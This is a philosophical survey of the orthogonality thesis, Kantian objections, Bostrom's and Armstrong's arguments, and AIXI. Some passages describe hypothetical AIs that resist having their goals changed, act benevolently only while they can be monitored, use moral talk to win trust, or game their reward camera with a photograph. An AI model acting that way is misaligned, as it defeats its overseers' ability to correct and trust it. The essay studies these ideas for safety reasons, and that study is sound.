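# The orthogonality thesis and the Kantian view: does superintelligence imply benevolence?

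## The question and the terms it turns on

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, where a final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent machine might have decent or terrible aims, and nobody could tell which from its intelligence alone. Followers of the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant hold instead that reason constrains an agent's ends, so a fully rational agent is also a moral one. The disagreement is older than computers, but it gained practical importance when philosophers and computer scientists began to think about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain.

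The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, took "almost every domain" to include scientific creativity, social skills and even general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify as a superintelligence, since it was good at only one game. The same paper is an early source of the paperclip maximiser, an example that later writers often return to. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears nobody any malice, but it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists with all its might any attempt to give it a different goal.

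In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Cannon (2021) argued that a superintelligence should be able to question a goal such as maximising paperclips. A person brought up to have that goal could think it over and give it up, so it would be odd if a far greater intellect could not. Bostrom had himself granted that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions better than human thinkers do, so far as reasoning and evidence can settle them. A paperclip maximiser could presumably explain better than any person why paperclips do not matter, but the question is whether it would then make fewer of them.

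Many people assume that superintelligence would bring benevolence, or something close to it. Simon Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models. Some then read that a breakthrough had rapidly raised its intelligence, and they rated it as more moral, though nothing in the story was about its morals. They also rated it as more dangerous, so the inference did not simply make them complacent.

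Human experience gives some support to the assumption that superintelligence implies benevolence. Leonard Dung's summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives counterexamples, including the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard, both Nazis. Exchanging examples like these won't do much to settle the question, because they are evidence about people and not about machines. All of them were humans who grew up among other people, and a machine might have no similar history.

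### Goals and two kinds of rationality

Money is an example of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it serves another goal. Someone might work overtime for money, want the money for a holiday, and want the holiday because they will enjoy it. The enjoyment is a final goal if they want it for its own sake. If a friend then offers them the holiday for free, they no longer have that reason to work overtime. Learning a fact can therefore remove an instrumental goal, but it is much less clear how learning could affect a final goal, and most of the dispute about superintelligence is about that.

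Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to given ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word "intelligence" for roughly this skill. The skill has little to do with whether the ends are good. A burglar who memorises the guards' shifts, brings the right tools and gets away with the jewels has plenty of it.

Being rational in the full sense means responding to all reasons, including any reasons there are for having some ends and not others. Bostrom borrows a case from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. If his dentist offers him surgery without anaesthetic next Tuesday or a mild twinge on Wednesday, he books the surgery. When Tuesday comes, it hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone,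 and he minds. His planning may be faultless, since he gets the appointment he prefers, but Parfit thought the preference itself was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent.

The word "any" in that definition is deliberate, because it leaves open whether there are reasons to have one final goal rather than another. A sceptic can accept the definition and hold that there are none, in which case the Tuesday man is merely unusual. A Kantian will answer that there are such reasons and that some are moral.

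Under these definitions, the orthogonality thesis and the Kantian view can both be true. A machine might be superb at finding means but unresponsive to reasons about ends. It would then fall short of full rationality by Kant's standard, but it could still harm people to get the resources it needed. So a Kantian who wants to reassure people about superintelligence must also show that a machine could not become that good at finding means without becoming responsive to reasons about ends.

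### Hume and Kant

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", meaning that it serves desires which it cannot itself criticise. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, explains the idea by contrasting beliefs with desires. We should change a belief that does not fit the world, but when a desire does not fit, we should change the world instead. A reader commenting under the essay fairly objected that facts can change plenty of desires on Hume's account too. A man who wants to drink the gin in his glass will stop wanting to when he learns that the glass holds gasoline. But he loses only an instrumental desire, and he still wants gin. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, drew the general consequence for machines that, if Hume was right, a system could have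 arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it was. Hume's claim is broader than the orthogonality thesis, because it is about reason as a whole and the thesis is only about intelligence in the instrumental sense, so someone can reject Hume's claim and still accept the thesis.

Kant held that reason itself can require or forbid ends. On this view, some values are more rational than others and, as Chalmers summarises it, a fully rational system would also be fully moral. The blog essay gives a looser version, in which gaining knowledge should change what a rational being desires, so that the desires of all rational beings would ultimately converge. The same reader also objected to this, because Kantians see the moral law as a formal principle to which anyone who acts is already committed, rather than a desire that well-informed beings happen to acquire. A person can act on that principle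 while still wanting to do the opposite. A machine that was rational in Kant's sense could therefore want paperclips as much as ever, but it would have to stop making them in ways that reason forbids, which presumably include turning people into paperclips.

### Being moral and being good to humans

Even if Kant was right and the argument carries over to machines, a moral superintelligence might not be benevolent. Benevolence here means concern for the welfare of others, and of human beings in particular, and morality might require something else. Dung concedes in a footnote to *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if human extinction were morally good, and adds that humans probably ought not to resist in that case. Müller and Cannon say much the same, and suggest that nobody should then call the outcome a risk.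 The logic is sound, so knowing that a superintelligence is moral is little reassurance unless we also know what morality requires.

David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" in their current form to walk the Earth at all. He uses "benevolence" more widely than this report does, including the animals humans eat and giving humans no special place. Chalmers reaches a milder conclusion by considering indifference. He writes that if a powerful system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, humans cannot expect to survive in the long run. If it values humans only as it values all conscious or intelligent life, their chances are "at best unclear". The Oxford University Press essay adds that superintelligences designed to be friendly to humans might reason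 their way to the conclusion that humans do not matter, and set them aside for some higher purpose. If that happened, the truth of the Kantian view would be bad for humans.

A machine could also be good to humans without being moral. It might devote itself to human comfort and treat every other animal as raw material. It might serve only the people who commissioned it, a danger that Bostrom raised in 2003. Or it might behave well only while doing so serves its other goals. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Lincoln Cannon reports a talk in which Joshua Fox, a writer on AI risk, separated "instrumental" benevolence from "axiomatic" benevolence. Instrumental benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward the agent. Axiomatic benevolence means that human welfare is among the agent's final goals. The axiomatic kind is the one worth having,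 because humans may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence.

### Possible, buildable, likely

People in this debate often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a superintelligence with bad goals could exist, that people could build one, and that they probably will.

The claim of possibility is weak, but it is enough to answer whether superintelligence *implies* benevolence, because one possible counterexample defeats an implication. Dung notes that even the orthogonality thesis may be stronger than the argument about danger requires, because the thesis covers more or less every final goal, while the argument has to cover only some bad ones.

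Humans may be unable to build a mind even if the laws of nature permit it. Armstrong asks separately whether highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist in theory, and whether humans could make them, assuming that humans can make artificial intelligence at all. He admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that humans could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. Bostrom cautions in a footnote that although nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including a goal that respects human beings. This caution applies to optimists as much as pessimists, since showing that a benevolent superintelligence is possible does not show how to make one.

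The likelihood of a bad outcome depends on who builds the system, with what methods and under what pressures. Real teams do not choose goals at random. Armstrong says that the first such systems will come from a specific team with specific aims, probably concentrating on a narrow part of the space of possible goals. For that team, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not produce good goals by itself.

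Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complained that people slide from the claim of possibility to the claim of likelihood without noticing. Cooper was writing for the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI, and ran two polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and Cooper concedes that some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean only "no strict logical implication". The complaint is still a good one, because "orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated" to anyone who has taken a statistics course, yet the thesis is compatible with a strong correlation. If human-friendly goals were about as easy to instil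 as any others, most superintelligences would probably have them, because most developers don't want to wipe out the world, and the orthogonality thesis would still be true.

Bostrom thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This claim bears on which goals a superintelligence is likely to have. It may be right, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

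### The debate since 2010

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an agent benevolent. The agent might find benevolence useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these was dependable without deliberate design. In the same year, Chalmers connected the question to Hume and Kant, and said that he sympathized more with Hume, though he could not be certain.

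Bostrom's 2012 paper named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording. A year later, Armstrong defended a narrower version by asking which agents could exist and which ones people could build. He deliberately avoided the debate over moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* included the thesis in its treatment of the dangers of AI. The book quickly drew academic attention, including a review by Miles Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, in the journal *Futures*.

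Müller and Cannon's objection appeared online in July 2021 and in print in *Ratio* in March 2022. They argued that the standard argument for existential risk relies on two different notions of intelligence. The claim that machines will escape human control assumes a general, humanlike intelligence, while the claim that those machines could have any goal assumes a merely instrumental one. Dung replied in 2024 that a superintelligence could be fully able to reconsider its goals yet have no motive to change them. He also challenged the argument from moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation, or a reason, to do it.

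## Bostrom's case that intelligence and goals are independent

### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explained that a mind of almost any ability could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". He asked the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. If the thesis is right, hardly any part of this graph is empty. It could include a dim machine whose goal is to make paperclips, a brilliant machine with the same goal, and an equally brilliant machine whose goal is to cure malaria.

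The philosopher John Danaher (2012) reviewed the paper on his blog in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*. He noted that "orthogonal" means "at right angles" in geometry, which would make the thesis uninteresting, so Bostrom must mean that intelligence and goals can each change without the other having to. We shouldn't take the graph too literally either, because goals have no natural order, so moving up the goal axis has no clear meaning. Cooper complained in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that people offer the graph as an argument when it only illustrates the conclusion. Someone who thinks that high intelligence brings goodness could draw the same axes and leave the area for highly intelligent agents with bad goals empty.

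Bostrom lists some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to have very complex goals, because complex goals take up memory. A system also has a goal only if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Writing "bring about global justice" on the side of a thermostat would not give the thermostat that goal. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid can exist, but it probably won't stay intelligent for long.

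Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) thought that Bostrom made too little of these exceptions. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) he argued that limits on memory rule out innumerable goals for any given mind, and that logic and physics rule out innumerable others that undermine themselves. He concluded that, strictly speaking, the exceptions defeat the thesis, which is true if "more or less any" means nearly all goals by count. But the memory exception matters mainly for unintelligent systems, and a superintelligence would presumably have room for any goal that a person could describe. Self-undermining goals, such as a wish to be stupid, are a problem for intelligent minds too, but a machine that acted on that wish would not be the kind people worry about. Cannon himself kept a milder version of the thesis, that final goals could vary far more than our experience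 of humans and animals suggests, and this is enough to support a warning about superintelligence.

The exceptions also depend on the agent's environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, on which each such pair is compatible in at least one environment. The mind that wants to be stupid fits the weak version, because it would stay clever in an environment where it couldn't alter itself. Bostrom's "in principle" suggests that he needs only the weak version, which is easier to defend but less informative about the environment we live in.

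### From the space of minds to the search for plans

Bostrom's argument starts from the range of minds that could exist. If the brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the bawdy British comedian, lay side by side, you might be unable to tell which was whose, though the two may seem about as different as people can be. He infers that human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, and that we misjudge the size of that space because we know only human minds.

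He then warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives to things that aren't human. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who recalled old science fiction covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too. Bostrom thinks that an AI could have motives even less human than the insect's. An alien would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young, and an alien from a social species might also care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. He writes that we can easily conceive of one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

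This is a good reason not to assume that a clever machine would resemble us, but it gives the thesis only limited support. If human minds are a small cluster, other kinds of mind may well be possible, but we don't yet know which. Being able to conceive of something also doesn't show that it is possible. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may easily conceive of a largest prime number, even though there can't be one.

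Most of the weight therefore falls on Bostrom's next claim, that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Classical decision theory gives a simple model of such a search. The agent works out the expected utility of each action *a* open to it and picks the action with the highest:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. P(s | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome *s* is if it takes action *a*, and U(s) is how much it values that outcome. Better prediction makes P more accurate, and a faster search lets the agent compare more actions, but neither changes U. If an engineer replaces a U that counts paperclips with one that counts cured patients, the rest of the agent works as before. Armstrong says that for an idealised planner of this kind the thesis "seems trivially true", though he goes on to ask about agents that people could actually build.

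*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation from the start by using different variables for what an agent knows and what it values. In living things, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the beginning. The objection is fair, since the formula shows that we can describe a mind with separate parts for knowledge and value, but not how to build one. However, it gives little support to the idea that intelligence brings goodness. Foxes and rabbits both learn what they need to survive, but they need very different things, so even if intelligence always comes with values, those values can differ and may be bad.

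### Three defences in case Hume was wrong

The formula builds in Hume's picture of the mind, with P representing beliefs and U representing desires. In Hume's theory of motivation, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was wrong, some beliefs might move an agent to act regardless of its desires, and greater knowledge could then change what it pursues.

Danaher calls this the motivating-belief objection and sets it out in steps. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them. Accurate moral beliefs forbid certain goals. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals. Hume's theory would block the argument by denying that moral beliefs motivate, but many philosophers reject Hume's theory. Bostrom prefers not to depend on it and describes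 three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate.

One possibility Bostrom raises is that a standing desire might be stronger than any motivating belief. A gambler may believe that he ought to stop, feel the pull of that belief, and place the bet anyway. Danaher doubts that moral beliefs would be overpowered in this way, because he thinks a moral belief gives an agent a decisive reason to act. But an agent may have a decisive reason without a decisive motive, as the gambler does. A more serious gap is that Bostrom does not explain why so strong a desire would last as the agent became more intelligent. The gambler's urge to bet might well fade if he became much more intelligent. To fill this gap, Bostrom needs his separate argument that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals.

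An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs at all. Danaher found this odd in 2012, since skill at finding means to an end surely includes skill at forming accurate beliefs about the world. He was more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), where he compared the idea with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, and that false beliefs might sometimes help. Many philosophers dispute Plantinga's argument, but Bostrom's requires a much weaker claim. To make paperclips, a machine needs true beliefs about steel, factories and the people who might try to stop it, but it is much less obvious that it needs true beliefs about what it ought to do.

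This is probably the best of the three defences, but it is in tension with Bostrom's earlier statement that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions better than people do. Answering them well would seem to require moral beliefs. He could reply that a machine with no moral beliefs would still know which acts people call wrong, and could predict their verdicts on new cases. It is unclear whether such knowledge would count as being good at ethics.

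The remaining possibility is a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom suggests the more neutral term "optimization process". Natural selection is a fair example, since it has produced eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything. Bostrom added that the defence would work if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher objected that this condition did little more than restate the orthogonality thesis, and he was right. Natural selection shows that a process without beliefs can find ingenious designs, but it doesn't show that someone could build a superintelligent one and point it at any goal they liked.

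Hume's theory is about all agents, but Bostrom needs only some possible agents of whom it is true. A philosopher who thinks that moral beliefs usually move people can therefore agree that there might be a mind in which they don't. In *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion from an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, one commenter who accepted Hume's theory called the distinction between it and the orthogonality thesis hair-splitting. The commenter argued that if strong desires override motivating beliefs, Hume's theory is close enough to true that the difference doesn't matter. But Bostrom didn't claim that desires override beliefs in every agent.

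Bostrom's three defences show only that there might be superintelligences that ignore their moral beliefs. They don't establish how many would.

### Future Tuesdays and the missing faculty

Another objection is that some preferences are so irrational that no rational agent could keep them. The standard example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit calls this indifference "a bare fact" about the man, so it doesn't rest on a mistaken belief about Tuesdays that someone could correct. Bostrom answers that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, and that the man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", and so be highly intelligent, even if his preference is irrational.

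Danaher thinks this misses why the example is persuasive. In his view, people who are very good at prediction and planning could not keep up such an attitude. It might clash with their other desires, or with their belief that they will still exist on Tuesday. If those skills do not lead to the fuller kind of rationality, he says, he doesn't know what else Bostrom has in mind.

Danaher is right that the preference causes trouble for a planner. Suppose the man has a mildly painful appointment on Wednesday, and his dentist charges £10 for any change. On Sunday he pays £10 to have an agonising procedure on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning he minds the pain, so he pays another £10 to go back to Wednesday. He now has the appointment he started with and £20 less. A good planner would foresee this, but he wouldn't have to give up his indifference to avoid it. On Sunday he could make the dentist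 promise to refuse any further changes. He would then keep the Tuesday appointment, which is what he wants on Sunday, and save the second £10.

Bostrom makes a similar point about beliefs elsewhere in the paper. If someone's beliefs violate the laws of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer them a set of bets on which they are certain to lose. But a person who never bets, or who doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, may have no strong reason to make their beliefs consistent. Instrumental skill gives the Tuesday man a reason to manage his odd preference, and perhaps to get rid of it if he easily can, but the preference is still possible. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this kind of inconsistency, because it wants paperclips every day. Even if Danaher is right about Tuesdays, he would need another argument to show that a skilled planner could not have a consistent but horrible goal.

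Bostrom replies to the moral realist in a similar way. He concedes that there may be objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would understand them, and that understanding them might necessarily move an agent to act. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp the moral facts, or some other part of full rationality. Similarly, a colour-blind person may be unable to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one and still play excellent chess. Bostrom adds that even a superintelligence need not be perfect at instrumental reasoning in every domain.

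Bostrom's reply depends on the moral faculty being separate from the planning faculty. We know that colour vision is separate from skill at chess because some colour-blind people play chess well. The nearest human case of brilliant planning without moral understanding would be a clever psychopath, but Cooper knows of no human being who lacks moral instincts altogether. Bostrom does not say what the missing faculty is or why a machine could do without it. Kantians deny that the moral faculty is separate, because they think the same reason that requires an agent to take the means to its ends also sets limits on those ends. If they are right, a machine could not have the planning faculty without the moral one, and Bostrom's reply fails.

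### The charge of truth by definition

Danaher tried to reconstruct the positive argument for the thesis and found only two premises and a conclusion: if two things are orthogonal, one can vary without any change in the other; intelligence and final goals are orthogonal; therefore, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The first premise only defines "orthogonal", so the argument rests on the second, which is almost the same as the conclusion. Danaher complained that Bostrom gives no formal defence of the second premise and instead answers objections, presumably hoping that the claim will look more plausible if it survives them. Bostrom answers the objection that rational agents could not have certain goals by saying that his claim is about intelligence, not rationality, a reply Danaher called "a dubious definitional game".

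His reconstruction leaves out Bostrom's positive argument that a search for good plans can serve any goal, but this is the part of Bostrom's case that looks most like a definition. If intelligence is skill at finding means to given ends, it seems to follow that it can serve any ends. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a widely used definition of intelligence as an ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. In a footnote, _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) remarks that this treats intelligence as separable from goals and so endorses the orthogonality thesis. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that most working definitions of artificial general intelligence also describe what a system can do, but not which goals it pursues.

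The charge is overstated, however, because a definition can't settle whether the thesis is true. Suppose we define strength as the weight a person can lift. This definition permits any combination of strength and body size, but nobody who weighs forty kilograms can lift a car. Similarly, defining intelligence as skill at finding means rules out the objection that an agent with terrible goals is unintelligent by definition. It leaves open whether anything could in fact become highly skilled at finding means without also coming to care about other people, so the thesis could be false even on Bostrom's own definition.

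Bostrom admits that low intelligence is incompatible with some complex goals, and Danaher asks whether high intelligence might likewise be incompatible with some trivial or inconsistent ones. Nothing in the 2012 paper rules this out. Danaher suggests that Bostrom could respond by supposing that nihilism is true and that intelligent beings tend to discover it. They would then see that no goal is ultimately better than any other, and intelligence would be compatible with any of them. But Danaher notes that a nihilist could hardly have an ultimate goal, so this would support only "a kind of" orthogonality thesis.

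Bostrom writes about intelligence in this sense because, he says, it is the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. We may also want to know whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable, but a system could fail by both standards and still have great influence on the world. This is a convincing answer to anyone who accuses him of changing the subject. A machine that dismantled the power grid for its copper would do the same harm whether or not philosophers called it rational. The answer gives us a reason to care about planning skill, but it does not show that planning skill can be combined with any goal.

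Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance in almost every domain, which presumably includes ethics, but he defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon based their objection on this difference. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepted that a superintelligence would have to be far better than people at ethical reasoning, but denied that this requires anything beyond instrumental intelligence, because he could think of no aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser might find moral philosophy very useful for winning people's trust.

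The reply shows that one machine could fit both of Bostrom's descriptions if ethical reasoning can be merely a tool. A Kantian would not grant this, and Häggström admits that his case has "a bit of circularity to it". He assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. If there are objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be compelled to follow, no superintelligence could keep that goal for long. Häggström doubts that such truths exist, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the idea.

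### What changed in the 2014 book

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom changed the presentation more than the argument. He dropped the phrase about axes along which agents "can freely vary" from the statement of the thesis, though the graph remains in the surrounding text. He stopped describing the constraints on the thesis as "weak" and called them "qualifications", which Lincoln Cannon considered an improvement. He moved Hume, the Tuesday man and the reply about moral facts to the endnotes, and cut the sentence that Danaher had called a restatement of the thesis.

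In the main text he added that people may doubt the thesis because it resembles some long-disputed philosophical positions, and that it should seem more credible once they see that it has "a different and narrower scope". He also allowed that there may be some sense of "rational" in which a paperclip maximiser could never be fully rational, but said it could still have "awesome faculties of instrumental reasoning". The book therefore explains more clearly what the thesis does not claim, but it contains no new argument that an agent can be skilled at planning without being responsive to moral reasons.

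Danaher saw little difference between the paper's arguments and the book's. He was still inclined to believe some version of the motivating-belief objection, but he was unsure of it because there are decent arguments against both moral realism and moral internalism. Given the possible consequences of a mistake, he concluded that we should probably proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true. This is sensible advice for anyone building a superintelligent machine, even if they aren't convinced by Bostrom's defences of the thesis.

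Between 2012 and 2014, Bostrom became more confident that calculating pi would be an easier goal to build into a machine than human welfare, going from "probably technically easier" to "a lot easier". His reason is that a programmer can easily write code that counts the digits a machine has calculated and stored, but nobody knows how to write code that measures human flourishing. A programmer in a hurry might therefore choose the meaningless goal. The comparison depends on somebody writing the goal directly into the program, which is not how developers make today's language models.

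Bostrom begins the next chapter of the book by calling the link between intelligence and final values "extremely loose". His arguments for the orthogonality thesis don't establish this, because they address only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He then suggests that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a random or simplistic final goal. This conclusion depends on his view of which goals are easy to program, so a reader who doubts that view can accept the orthogonality thesis without accepting the conclusion.

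## Armstrong's case from the agents that could exist or be built

Armstrong tried to support the orthogonality thesis directly, by describing agents that would make it true, whereas Bostrom had mostly defended it by answering objections. When Armstrong posted a draft online in 2012, he said he was writing mainly for philosophers who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality. He said he would consider the paper a success if it made them argue for that assumption.

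### A narrower thesis

Armstrong concedes at the start that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples uses the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of proof rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Each time the agent becomes more intelligent, the statement it has to prove changes. A simpler example, from Bostrom, is a mind that wants to be stupid, though Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such a mind could have become clever. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

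He also excludes goals that are too complex to use. An agent couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if checking what its goal was took twenty years each time. Apart from the two kinds of goals he excludes, he claims that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

The restricted thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that an agent's goals will stay the same as its intelligence grows. It also allows goals that nobody could achieve. An agent might want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". It would soon realise that it had to show that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. An agent can have a goal without being able to reach it, which answers part of Lincoln Cannon's complaint that logic rules out innumerable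 goals.

Armstrong uses a loose test for whether an agent has a goal. The agent passes if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. A machine could pass this test without judging that ice cream was worth making. Kantians may find the test too easy, since Kant thought of an end as something a rational being chooses. But the test suits Armstrong's purpose, because he wants to know what a machine would do.

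Armstrong's argument leaves moral realism aside. He avoided even the term in his draft because, as he told a commenter, criticising a position directly "raises defensive hackles". In the published paper, he explains that philosophers cannot currently settle the dispute over moral realism by observation, whereas he considers the question of which motivations people could program into an AI mainly empirical. He also hopes that studying machines will show which kinds of agent moral arguments could move. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the detonation because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. He names as an opponent the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being, but he doesn't say where Gewirth's argument goes wrong.

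### Ideal agents

Armstrong's first example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes it as a Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment and acts to maximise its expected future reward. A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, and a computable environment is one that a computer program could simulate.

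AIXI starts with all the programs that might be producing its experiences and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it drops the programs that predicted something else. It then works out how much future reward each action would bring if each remaining program were the true one. Leaving out some detail, it gives an action *a* the score

V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a)

and takes the action with the highest score. The sum runs over the programs *q* that fit everything AIXI has observed, ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and R(q, a) is the future reward that the program predicts after the action.

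Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. The shorter program has four times the weight. It predicts a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right, while the longer program predicts nothing for left and 3 for right. Taking the longer program's weight as one unit, left scores 4 and right scores 3, so AIXI goes left. If AIXI later sees something the shorter program ruled out, it will go right.

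No computer could run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Armstrong is interested in it because its calculation is the same whatever the reward is for. If someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can reward AIXI for that progress, and in theory it would be better at getting the reward than any other agent (up to a finite constant).

In the draft, Armstrong had made the stronger claim that AIXI could maximise any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only a reward that reaches it through its senses. Armstrong thanked the commenter, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead. The correction matters because AIXI's final goal is reward, and anything else is only a means to it. Suppose a camera counts paperclips and sends AIXI one unit of reward for each. If AIXI could get more reward by holding a photograph of paperclips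 in front of the camera, it would do that.

AIXI therefore shows only that one kind of intelligence can serve any scheme of rewards, not that it can have any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article that Yudkowsky edited, makes a similar point about a computable version of AIXI, which would be hard to adapt to care about creating massive diamonds. According to the article, this doesn't undermine the thesis, which requires only that some design suits each goal. Armstrong offers another design, in which a vast computer outside the universe understands the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it. Such an agent could care about actual paperclips, because the computer would predict the paperclips themselves.

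### From the ideal agent to a real one

Neither of these ideal agents could exist in our world. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, with only observations and actions passing between them. A real machine is part of the world it is learning about, and a hammer blow could damage it.

To get from ideal agents to real ones, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. With its enormous intelligence, the designer would find the most effective machine possible. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the machine it designs is not. To deny the thesis, he continues, is to say that for some goal G:

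- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources;
- a wealthy human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it;
- alien societies would fail in the same ways;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G;
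- no evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he also says that the later ones follow from the first, so they add little to its implausibility. The first claim is just the denial of the restricted thesis for G.

The argument about the designer assumes what is in dispute. Unlimited intelligence would let the designer find the best machine there could be, but that machine might not be very good. No engineer, however clever, could design a perpetual motion machine. Armstrong says that the real AI can exist "if the super-agent can succeed", and someone who rejects the thesis will deny that the super-agent can. If no physically possible agent could plan brilliantly while ignoring morality, a designer with an immoral goal would find only mediocre planners.

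The thought experiment still makes the thesis more plausible. If an ideal planner can serve any goal, then whatever prevents a real planner from doing so must come from its limits, such as its memory and speed. A shortage of memory seems unlikely to make a machine benevolent. More plausibly, a limited machine would need shortcuts, some of which would suit some goals better than others, but this gives no reason to expect the favoured goals to be good.

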